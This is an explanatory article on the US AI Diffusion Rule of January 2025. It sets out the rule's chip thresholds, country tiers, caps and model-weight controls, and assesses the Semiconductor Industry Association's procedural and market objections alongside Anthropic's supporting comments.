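# The Semiconductor Industry Association's January 2025 objection to the AI Diffusion Rule

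## What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade group, says it represents 99% of the industry by revenue. On 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration released a rule that would require exporters to get a licence to send advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to any country. The SIA objected the same day, arguing mainly that the government had rushed the rule and that worldwide licensing would hand markets to competitors.

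The AI Diffusion Rule's formal title is "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

### Earlier controls and the reasons for new ones

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China or to certain companies on a government blacklist. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to buyers anywhere whose parent company was based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described these controls as a line around China and a small handful of other countries, which slightly understates the 2023 extension.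 The January 2025 rule was still a large expansion. It required a licence for every destination, including allies, with exceptions for sales that BIS considered safe.

BIS also extended its foreign direct product rule for AI chips to cover the whole world. Under this kind of rule, US controls can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used certain US technology or software. Without the change, the new requirement would have missed many AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's.

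The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the government's case in the preamble to the official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It warned that in the wrong hands, the most capable AI models could improve military planning, help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. Training such a model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, so BIS reasoned that it could influence who trains these models by controlling where such clusters go.

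The 2022 controls rested on the judgement that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. By 2025 BIS was worried about large quantities of chips in countries that were not hostile, from which chips or finished models might reach hostile ones. The preamble cites "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls, but does not quantify that trade. BIS concluded that it needed to see every large transaction, and that the largest clusters should be located where the risk of diversion or misuse was comparatively low, which in practice meant the United States and a short list of allies.

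BIS also conceded in the preamble that American developers might need to build data centres abroad to serve foreign customers, and that companies outside the United States might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss. It included the exceptions and approval schemes to address these concerns, and it put no new restriction on using AI models over the internet.

### Which chips, and how to count them

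An exporter first had to check the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US controls. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip fell under the worldwide requirement if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (performance relative to chip area) was at least 5.92. The requirement also covered computers containing such chips. For a band of weaker chips, BIS kept the existing requirement, which applied only to certain countries.

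Nvidia's H100, the standard data centre chip of the period, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. This matches conversions published at the time. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 each. BIS still uses TPP. In a later rule on sales to China, it set a threshold of 21,000 TPP and named Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, as a chip below it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

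### The buyer's country and the buyer's parent

Next came the buyer. The rule sorted the world into three groups, which commentators call tiers.

| Group | Members | Treatment of an order for controlled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States itself and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand, plus 12 in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) | No individual licence, once the buyer signs a certification |
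| Tier 2 | Every country outside the other two groups | Small orders exempt; larger ones need a licence and count towards a country cap, unless the buyer has special approval |
| Tier 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Existing strict rules, with a presumption that BIS refuses the licence |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of Tier 2 countries at approximately 120, but a count based on United Nations membership gives about 150. That count starts with the 193 member states and subtracts the United States, the 17 Tier 1 allies that are members (Taiwan is not), and the 22 countries in Perkins Coie's list for Tier 3. Either way, Tier 2 covered most of the world's countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore.

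To determine a buyer's tier, BIS considered the buyer's location, where the company had its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. It therefore treated the French subsidiary of a Chinese company as a Chinese buyer. The French subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the Tier 1 exemption either, because that exemption required both the buyer's site and its parent to be in Tier 1.

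The regulations are unclear about cases where only a company's headquarters or only its data centre is in Tier 1. The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives a presumption of approval to applications for sites in Tier 1 or for companies headquartered there, but it also applies the country caps to sites or companies outside Tier 1. Read literally, both provisions cover an Indian company's data centre in France and an American company's data centre in India. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly clarified this in its published answers to common questions, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Under those answers, chips that a company without special approval received under a licence counted against the host country's cap.

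### The licence exceptions

A licence exception lets a seller export a controlled item without an individual licence if certain conditions are met. The AI Diffusion Rule relied mainly on four such exceptions.

The exception for Tier 1 was the broadest. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify, among other things, that it would not, without permission, pass the chips on to companies outside Tier 1 or rent them to those companies for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP in total, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to file that certificate with BIS. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that no restrictions applied to sales to 18 key allies, which was close to right about quantities but left out the conditions on resale and rental.

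The most useful exception for Tier 2 covered small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, from all sellers combined, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors did not qualify. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this limit. That may well be true, but it refers to the number of orders rather than the number of chips.

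The other two were narrower. One let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips for development, manufacture or storage, so that parts could keep moving through the supply chain. The second exempted powerful chips, such as gaming cards, that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS extended it from a few countries to almost everywhere.

### The country cap

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the small-order limit had to apply for a licence, with a purchase order attached. BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke, got lost or moved elsewhere were subtracted from the total. BIS promised to publish a running tally for each country.

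Once a country's allocation was used up, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". In export-control usage, this is stricter than the presumption of denial that applied to China, although China faced that presumption from the first chip. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

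A cloud company with its headquarters and data centre in Brazil, a Tier 2 country, could order 1,500 H100s without the seller needing a licence. At 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 23.7 million TPP, which is under the yearly small-order limit, so the sale requires only a certificate from the buyer and notice to BIS. For 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP, the seller would have to apply for a licence. BIS would presumably grant it, but the order would use a fifth of the allocation that Brazil's buyers without special approval share until the end of 2027. If the company's parent were Chinese, BIS would presume denial even for ten chips, because the small-order exception excludes such buyers.

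### Validated end users

Controlled chips sent to a large data centre operator did not count towards a country's cap if BIS had approved the operator in advance as a validated end user. BIS had opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule split it into a universal and a national version, and the exemption from the country's cap applied to both.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, the American cloud companies above all. One approval let an operator build in any country outside Tier 3, subject to limits on how it spread its AI computing power:

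- no more than 25% of its total outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could thus place up to 70,000 of them in India and up to 250,000 across all of Tier 2, while at least 500,000 had to stay in the United States. The limits were proportional to the company's total, so building more in the United States and allied countries allowed it to build more elsewhere.

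National status was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, and each approval covered one country. For this status, BIS set absolute limits that rose each quarter. A company could have up to 633 million TPP installed in a country in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), 1.58 billion by the end of that year, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the last figure as 320,000 advanced chips. BIS chose the limits to keep these clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

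By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unapproved buyers there combined could have obtained under the ordinary cap. Several approved companies could have operated in the same country, each with its own allowance. The rule's effect on a Tier 2 country's chip supply would therefore have depended heavily on how many operators BIS approved, and how fast.

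Approval required operators to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, screen their staff, guard against tampering and report their chip holdings twice a year. They also had to end any reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 producers. Applicants for national status had to show how they would verify that the chips stayed in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers, and BIS could also seek assurances from the host government before approving them.

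### Model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, which no earlier US export control had singled out. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could store such weights in their own facilities in Tier 2 countries if they met security conditions. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction.

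The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations when it wrote the rule.

### The timetable

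The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The official text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 15 January. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when issued or soon after and is open to public comment afterwards. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and comments were due the same day. Some of the security requirements for data centres had a compliance date of 15 January 2026. Companies could use the new exceptions from publication.

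The main compliance date, 15 May, had no practical effect because BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS also said it would formalise the rule's rescission in a later Federal Register notice and issue a replacement.

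## The January 2025 statement and the complaint about rushed issuance

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published its objection, *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), at 7:15 a.m. on 13 January 2025. It consists mainly of four sentences, fewer than 100 words in all, from John Neuffer, the association's president and chief executive. In an introductory line, the SIA said the rule imposes "global restrictions and onerous licensing requirements". The SIA gave no figures and did not mention the country tiers, the caps, validated end users or model weights.

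### What Neuffer claimed

Neuffer's first complaint was that the policy was "being rushed out the door days before a presidential transition". Donald Trump took office a week later. Neuffer also said that the government had acted "without any meaningful input from industry", which officials disputed.

Neuffer warned that the rule risked "unintended and lasting damage" to the economy. The next president could withdraw the rule, so the damage would outlive it only if foreign customers switched to other suppliers while the rule was in force and then stayed with them. That is possible, since software written for one maker's AI chips often needs rework to run on another's. Neuffer explained the risk by saying the United States would be "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", but he did not name the markets or the competitors.

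He ended by offering to work with "leaders in Washington" on an alternative that would protect national security and let American companies compete. The Biden administration had seven days left, so the offer was in practice to its successor and to Congress. After the change of president, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the SIA reportedly suggested that the new administration review what the Biden-era policies had achieved.

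### The SIA's other protests

The statement was short partly because the SIA had already made its case. On 20 December 2024 it joined four other technology trade groups in a letter to Jeffrey Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The other signatories were TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (SIIA, 2024), names the regions and suppliers that Neuffer later left out. The five groups argued that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might see the caps as an attempt to hold back their development and turn to other suppliers, including "Chinese state-linked companies". They also doubted that BIS had the staff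 to run a worldwide licensing system.

The SIA then issued its own statement shortly before the release, no later than 10 January, when the trade news site SemiMedia reported it in *SIA* (2025). Clarke, in *SIA, Nvidia slam proposed global restrictions on US AI chip exports*, quoted its central complaint about the "unprecedented scope and complexity" of a regulation that officials had developed "without industry input". The SIA asked the government either to issue a proposed rule, which the Trump administration could then finish or drop, or to leave the whole matter to the new administration. ITI separately asked for a proposed rule, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule*.

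On 13 January, the day of Neuffer's statement, the SIA also signed a letter to President Biden with ITI, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), the chip supply-chain group SEMI and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council (STLC). The letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), was almost entirely about procedure. The signatories objected that BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule without first issuing a proposal, and that it was about to issue another rule on chips and high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI systems. They asked Biden to make officials "immediately cease publication of last-minute regulations".

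The request failed. Within days, BIS issued a second interim final rule, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Under it, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips and wafers are controlled AI chips unless the maker shows otherwise. In the same document, however, BIS gave the industry more time by extending a comment period.

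The SIA had reacted much more calmly to earlier chip controls. In October 2022, when BIS first restricted AI chip sales to China, the *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) said the association was "assessing the impact" and working with the government on compliance. It asked only for targeted implementation, in collaboration with other countries. A year later, the *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) was a little sharper, saying that the SIA was "evaluating the impact" and warning that overly broad, unilateral controls would "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere".

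Both of the SIA's main arguments against the AI Diffusion Rule were at least 15 months old. Its October 2023 statement contains the argument about lost markets. The argument about consultation appears three months earlier in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), which urged the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had engaged more with industry and experts. Although the SIA may make these arguments against any new control, it had not previously responded to a finished rule by attacking how the government made it, and the 2025 rule's worldwide reach gave it more reason to do so.

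### What the law required

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment for most federal regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, considers them, and issues a final rule that responds to the main points. If an agency skips this process without a valid reason, a court can strike the rule down. With an interim final rule, the agency issues the rule first and invites comments afterward.

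In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted BIS's work under that Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's general provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). BIS therefore had no duty to publish a proposed rule, and a company could not have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act because BIS had not published one. A company might still have claimed that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but the lack of a comment period would probably not have supported either claim.

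The same section requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress in advance of proposed amendments to the export regulations, and to explain the reasons for them. The 2018 Act also requires a notice and comment period when officials identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that may need new controls, according to the statutory text on govinfo. Congress did not require public comment for ordinary amendments.

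Neuffer did not call the rule unlawful, but the letter to Biden came closer when its signatories accused agencies of regulating "without following federal rulemaking processes". That accusation is misleading for export controls, because the process they described was optional. They also exaggerated when they called the administration's conduct "an unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". BIS had issued its October 2022 and October 2023 chip controls as interim final rules too, and the letter itself mentions another from December 2024 that took effect immediately.

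The first Trump administration also made major changes to chip controls in its final months, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a think tank analysis of the December 2024 rules. The January 2025 rule was still unusual because it created a worldwide licensing system without a prior proposal and with a week left in Biden's term.

### The dispute over economic significance

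The December letter came closest to making a legal argument. The five groups wrote that they understood that officials had designated the rule "not economically significant". They found this implausible because the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold for a "significant regulatory action". They added that a rule above the threshold would require public participation. Their footnote cites Executive Order 14094, which Biden issued in April 2023 to change how the White House reviews regulations.

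This argument is weaker than it looks. The threshold applies to a rule's annual effect on the economy, not to the value of the industry. If a rule crosses it, the agency must give the White House a fuller analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The order encourages agencies to involve the public, but it does not undo the exemption that Congress gave export controls, and companies cannot enforce the order in court.

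The groups seem to have been right about the label. The rule's online record in the Federal Register (2025) marks it as "significant" and gives its priority category as "Other Significant", which agencies use for rules important enough for White House review but outside the top economic class. The category comes from a spring 2025 agenda entry that the Trump administration had already retitled as a rescission, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials classified the rule in January.

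The label is hard to defend. An Nvidia H100 cost roughly $30,000, so the rule would have reached the $200 million threshold if it had prevented the sale of 7,000 chips a year worldwide. Each Tier 2 country's cap was about 50,000 chips, and BIS expected some countries to want more, since the caps would otherwise have had no purpose. BIS could have answered that AI chips were scarce, so sellers would have found other buyers and the net loss would have been smaller. But compliance costs and the effect on where companies built data centres would also have counted toward the threshold.

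A higher classification would have required officials to estimate the costs in more detail, and the industry could then have disputed their estimate. It would not have given the SIA a right to comment before the rule took effect. In its formal comments of April 2025, the SIA still called the framework "economically significant" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

### How much consultation took place

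Officials said they had engaged with industry, members of Congress and allied governments in the months before the release, but the official documents focus more on discussion inside the government. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that the changes followed "extensive U.S. government consideration" of how advanced AI affects national security. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) similarly calls the regulations "the product of a broad interagency process," even though they came out in the administration's closing days. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that officials improvised the rule, but it does not show that they tested it with the companies that would have to follow it.

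The SIA's own description of the consultation varied.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Joint letter to Zients and Sullivan | "lack of meaningful and substantive stakeholder engagement" |
| By 10 January 2025 | SIA statement before the release | "developed without industry input" |
| 13 January 2025 | Neuffer's statement | "without any meaningful input from industry" |
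| 13 January 2025 | Joint letter to Biden | "absent industry consultation" |
| 15 April 2025 | SIA's formal comments | "without formal industry consultation" |

The complaint in two of the five texts is that there was no consultation. In the other three, it is that the consultation was not meaningful or not formal, which is compatible with the officials' account, because companies can meet officials many times without seeing a draft or learning its thresholds. The industry knew a good deal about this draft, since by 20 December the five groups were objecting to the country caps and even to the rule's classification. However, they described their information as "reports" of a forthcoming rule, and objecting to reports is a poor substitute for commenting on the text. The April version of the complaint is the most defensible.

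Consultation might have improved the rule. Jeannette Chu, a vice president of the National Foreign Trade Council, argued in an NFTC (2025) release that even careful regulations can have unintended consequences, and that talking to experts in industry and academia reduces this risk. The SIA's April comments contain a plausible example. The licence exception for the supply chain left out repair, so companies could have needed a licence to send a chip back to be fixed. Chip companies would probably have noticed this in a draft, and they might also have caught the ambiguity about which data centres counted against a country's cap.

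### The case for acting in January

BIS gave companies 120 days from publication to comment on the rule and to comply with most of its requirements. Goods already on their way to a port on 15 May could still go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. BIS said in the preamble that the delay would let companies study the rule and comment on it "before compliance is required". If the signatories of the letter to Biden meant to include this rule when they complained of regulations that "call for immediate compliance", they were wrong. BIS also held a virtual public briefing, but only on 15 January, after the rule's release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

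In April, the SIA pointed out that comments closed on the day compliance began, so BIS had no time to revise the rule in response before companies had to follow it. The SIA filed its comments 30 days early for this reason. The docket had 67 comments when it closed, but by then the Commerce Department had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Officials also told reporters why they would not leave the decision to the next administration. They estimated the American lead in AI at six to 18 months and wanted to protect it before rivals could stockpile chips and catch up. The White House added that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, in ways the rule was meant to prevent.

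A standard argument against announcing export controls in advance, that buyers can stockpile before the controls begin, does not fit this rule very well. Most buyers outside the existing controls could keep ordering without a licence until 15 May, so they had four months to stockpile anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would count exports towards the country caps from 1 January 2025, which may have reduced the incentive. But a proposed rule with a comment period of one or two months, followed quickly by a final rule, would not necessarily have given buyers much more time.

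Publishing only a proposal, however, would have left the final decision to Trump, whose administration could have let it lapse by doing nothing. An interim final rule stays in force until an agency formally removes it, and in that respect the SIA's complaint about the transition was well founded. In May 2026, a year after the Commerce Department stopped enforcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

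## The case against country tiers and chip caps

In his January statement, Neuffer asserted that the rule would hand markets to competitors, but he did not explain how. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) explained this in 11 pages of comments filed with BIS on 15 April 2025. It accepted that export controls are an important security tool, but called this rule flawed and asked for "a significant rethink".

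### How the markets would be lost

The separate points in the SIA's comments add up to one argument. Caps and paperwork make the supply of American chips uncertain, so foreign buyers turn to other suppliers. Those suppliers gain the customers and money they need to improve, while American companies lose sales and the influence that comes from having other countries build AI on their products.

The SIA supports the first step of its argument fairly well, mostly by citing the rule itself. Once a country's cap was full, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse further licences. A company in a Tier 2 country planning a data centre in stages could not know whether chips would be available for the last stage, because that depended on other buyers' orders in that country. BIS argued that a three-year plan gave the industry predictability, but it declined to set any allocations beyond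 2027. The SIA also renewed its doubts about BIS's staffing, now that the government was cutting jobs.

The SIA's only evidence for the second link is two stories in the *South China Morning Post*. One reported that Alibaba's cloud business was offering more AI models and tools overseas. The other, from May 2024, reported that Huawei had unveiled an Arabic language model and a data centre in Egypt. The SIA cites them to show that foreign cloud companies were expanding in emerging markets. That is true, but they were expanding before the caps existed. The SIA names no customer that had switched, or threatened to switch, because of American controls.

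The SIA asserts the last two links without supporting them. It does not explain how much business a rival would need to become competitive, and it gives no estimate of lost sales, although its members had the order data to make one.

The SIA asked that future controls rest on "a verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign products are available in sufficient quantities, but its own comments contain no such assessment. It also conceded that the alternatives might be "less advanced and secure" than American technology, so its argument holds only if buyers would accept worse chips and suppliers have enough of them to sell.

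The SIA's members sell the chips the rule restricted and would have borne much of the cost of complying, so they had good reason to look for problems and were well placed to find them. Their objections to particular provisions are generally better supported than their forecast about world markets.

### Tiers and allies

US export regulations already sort countries into groups that exporters know well. Two of these groups, A:5 and A:6, contain countries that the SIA described as low-risk and broadly aligned with US foreign policy. The SIA wanted BIS to use the existing groups instead of a new list of 18 countries.

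BIS's stated criteria for Tier 1 were that a country's government had taken measures against diversion and that its companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. However, the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces lists the Tier 1 countries without explaining why any particular country was included or excluded.

BIS also used the older groups in its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which gave favourable treatment to chip designers based in Taiwan or in groups A:1 and A:5, reasoning that these places "share the U.S. government's interest in countering diversion" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS could defend using two lists, because trusting a company to describe its chips honestly is a smaller step than letting a country host enormous clusters of them. But it did not explain why Poland and Czechia, which are both in A:5, were trustworthy enough for one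 purpose and not the other. A:5 also includes India, so the SIA's proposal would have eased restrictions on much more than a few overlooked European markets.

The SIA complained that "more than twenty NATO allies" were in Tier 2, but the correct number is 19. Of NATO's 32 members, 13 were in Tier 1, including the United States. The other 19 were all in Tier 2: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. The error barely weakens the SIA's point, since the rule still put most of America's NATO allies in the same group as countries with which the United States has no alliance.

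Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, filed its own submission two weeks after the SIA. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule but suggests letting countries with good data centre security and technology controls move between tiers. It also suggests letting Tier 2 governments get more chips by signing agreements to prevent smuggling. The rule already allowed a government to double its country's cap in this way, but set out no procedure for promotion to Tier 1.

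### The caps

Every Tier 2 country had the same basic cap of about 50,000 H100s, whatever its size. The SIA's example was India and Luxembourg. Under the cap, Luxembourg could have had roughly one chip for every 13 residents, and India one for every 29,000.

The comparison between India and Luxembourg exaggerates the cap's practical effect, because neither small orders nor chips for validated end users counted towards it. India would have attracted far more approved operators than Luxembourg because its market is larger. But India's chip supply would still have depended on which companies applied and how quickly BIS approved them. BIS could easily have written a cap that varied with population or economic output.

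The SIA also predicted that companies would apply early, and for more chips than they needed, to secure a share before competitors did. The rule's wording makes this plausible, because BIS planned to add up the computing power it had licensed to each country. A company could apparently use up part of the cap with approvals for chips it had not yet received. The rule required a purchase order, which would have discouraged purely speculative requests but not early ones.

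Another objection was that a single large cloud company could fill a country's entire cap. BIS had largely dealt with this by exempting validated end users from the cap, since the companies most able to order 50,000 chips were among the most likely to win approval. Some risk remained because an approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location, and a company in a hurry might have sought an ordinary licence instead.

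But the exemption strengthens the SIA's next complaint, that the scheme for universal validated end users appeared designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. Large companies with approval could expand outside the caps, while smaller companies without it competed for the chips the caps allowed. A smaller company could seek national status, but it would have needed a separate approval for each country, and the security requirements would have been a greater burden for it.

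The SIA offers no evidence that BIS intended this result, and BIS had a security reason to prefer operators it could vet. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to dislike the result, because a few huge customers can bargain harder than many small ones, and some of them, including Amazon and Google, design their own AI chips.

Both sides criticized the small-order exception. The limit was equal to about 1,700 H100s a year. The SIA said it was already out of date because some members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. For a chip four times as powerful as the H100, the limit would be about 425 chips a year.

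Those 425 chips would do as much computing as the 1,700, so faster chips would not have reduced how much computing a small buyer could do. The SIA's better point is that ordinary computing needs grow too. Unlike the limits for national validated end users, the small-order limit had no scheduled increases, so an exception meant for routine business would gradually have covered less of it.

Anthropic wanted the limit lowered because it saw a smuggling risk in letting orders of 1,700 H100s, which it valued at about $40 million, proceed without review. BIS applied the limit to each ultimate parent company, so a smuggler with several front companies under separate owners could have claimed several allowances. Anthropic suggested that the government committee that reviews end users choose the new limit after weighing smuggling against legitimate trade, and did not propose a number itself. The SIA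 and Anthropic disagreed about this trade-off, and neither supplied the data that would settle it, such as the distribution of order sizes or the share of smuggled chips that moved in small lots.

### Double counting in the supply chain

The SIA's most technical objection concerns unfinished chips. A factory called a foundry makes many chips at once on a silicon wafer. The wafer, or the pieces cut from it (dies), may then go to other countries for testing and packaging before the finished chips reach their users.

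In the SIA's hypothetical example, a batch of wafers has a real computing capacity of 0.9 million TPP, equal to about 57 H100s. The wafers and dies pass through factories in several countries, and their full capacity is counted again as they move. The total recorded across all the countries is 2.7 million TPP, three times the real figure.

The 2.7 million is a worldwide total, and the rule had no worldwide cap. But individual countries with large packaging industries, such as Malaysia, could have reached their own caps because of chips that stayed only a few weeks before going elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, just over 1% of them passing through one country would equal its three-year cap.

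The Foundry Due Diligence Rule made the problem larger by bringing in wafers unrelated to AI. BIS wanted to stop designers from misdescribing AI chips to get a foundry to make them for China, so it presumed that logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with non-planar transistors, were controlled data centre chips. That presumption could cover a phone or laptop processor.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provided ways around the presumption, which address much of the SIA's objection. It initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 packaging companies. Designers based in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5 could also qualify as "authorised" if they agreed to certain reporting. Under the supply-chain exception, private companies outside Tier 3 could ship chips from approved or authorised designers to each other without a licence.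 These shipments would apparently not have counted towards the caps, since BIS planned to count only licensed chips.

Designers who were neither approved nor authorised, and factories under government control, could not use the exception. The SIA also objected that a foundry could not rely on an unapproved designer's specifications, so it might have no way to calculate the TPP figure that BIS expected in a licence application. An approved packaging company could certify that the finished chip had too few transistors to be an AI chip, but this would not provide a TPP figure for a chip that was controlled.

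Double counting was therefore a real flaw, but a narrower one than the SIA's example suggests. The rule described the caps as limits on the chips *installed* in a country, and BIS could have fixed most of the problem by stating that unfinished chips passing through did not count.

### Anthropic's case for the caps

Anthropic disagreed with the SIA's main argument. It thought American chips were so scarce and so much better than Chinese ones that countries with large AI ambitions would have to accept American conditions.

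Anthropic compared chips by performance per watt, which matters because electricity is a major cost and constraint for data centres. Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 1.04 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic also pointed to low manufacturing yields and weak software, citing a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek thought a viable Chinese alternative was years away.

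If Nvidia could sell every chip it made, a chip refused to a buyer in Brazil would go to a buyer in Texas, and American companies would lose few sales. This is a good answer to the SIA's concern about revenue while the shortage lasts, but a weaker answer to its concern about influence, because developers in Tier 2 countries could learn to use another supplier's chips even if Nvidia's total sales stayed the same.

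Anthropic also valued the caps for keeping AI infrastructure in the United States. It warned that cheap energy and subsidies would otherwise draw data centres abroad, as happened with solar panel and battery manufacturing. The SIA objected that the rule limited building abroad without supporting it at home. That description is fair, though an American company could raise its foreign allowance by building more in the United States.

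Anthropic argued that worldwide licensing would make it harder for Chinese buyers to use front companies in third countries. It cited a Singapore prosecution over servers worth $390 million. Singapore was in Tier 2, so a single order of that size would have needed a licence. The rule could therefore have had security benefits even if the SIA was right about its costs, and the SIA said little in its comments about how else to stop such diversion.

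Anthropic had interests of its own. It needs enormous numbers of chips to train and run the AI models it sells, and it complained in its submission that American AI companies could not get enough. Limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for companies like Anthropic and make it harder for foreign competitors to catch up.

### Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

The most useful evidence on this question is about how many chips China can make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Their article summarises a longer Epoch AI report, which is the source of the figures below. Epoch AI sells no chips but has done paid work for AI developers, including OpenAI.

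| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 produced | 4.5 million sold |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026, in H100 equivalents (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Many of Huawei's recent chips used foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This weakens the third step in the SIA's argument, because extra orders from Brazil or Malaysia would not have given Huawei more memory, at least for the first few years.

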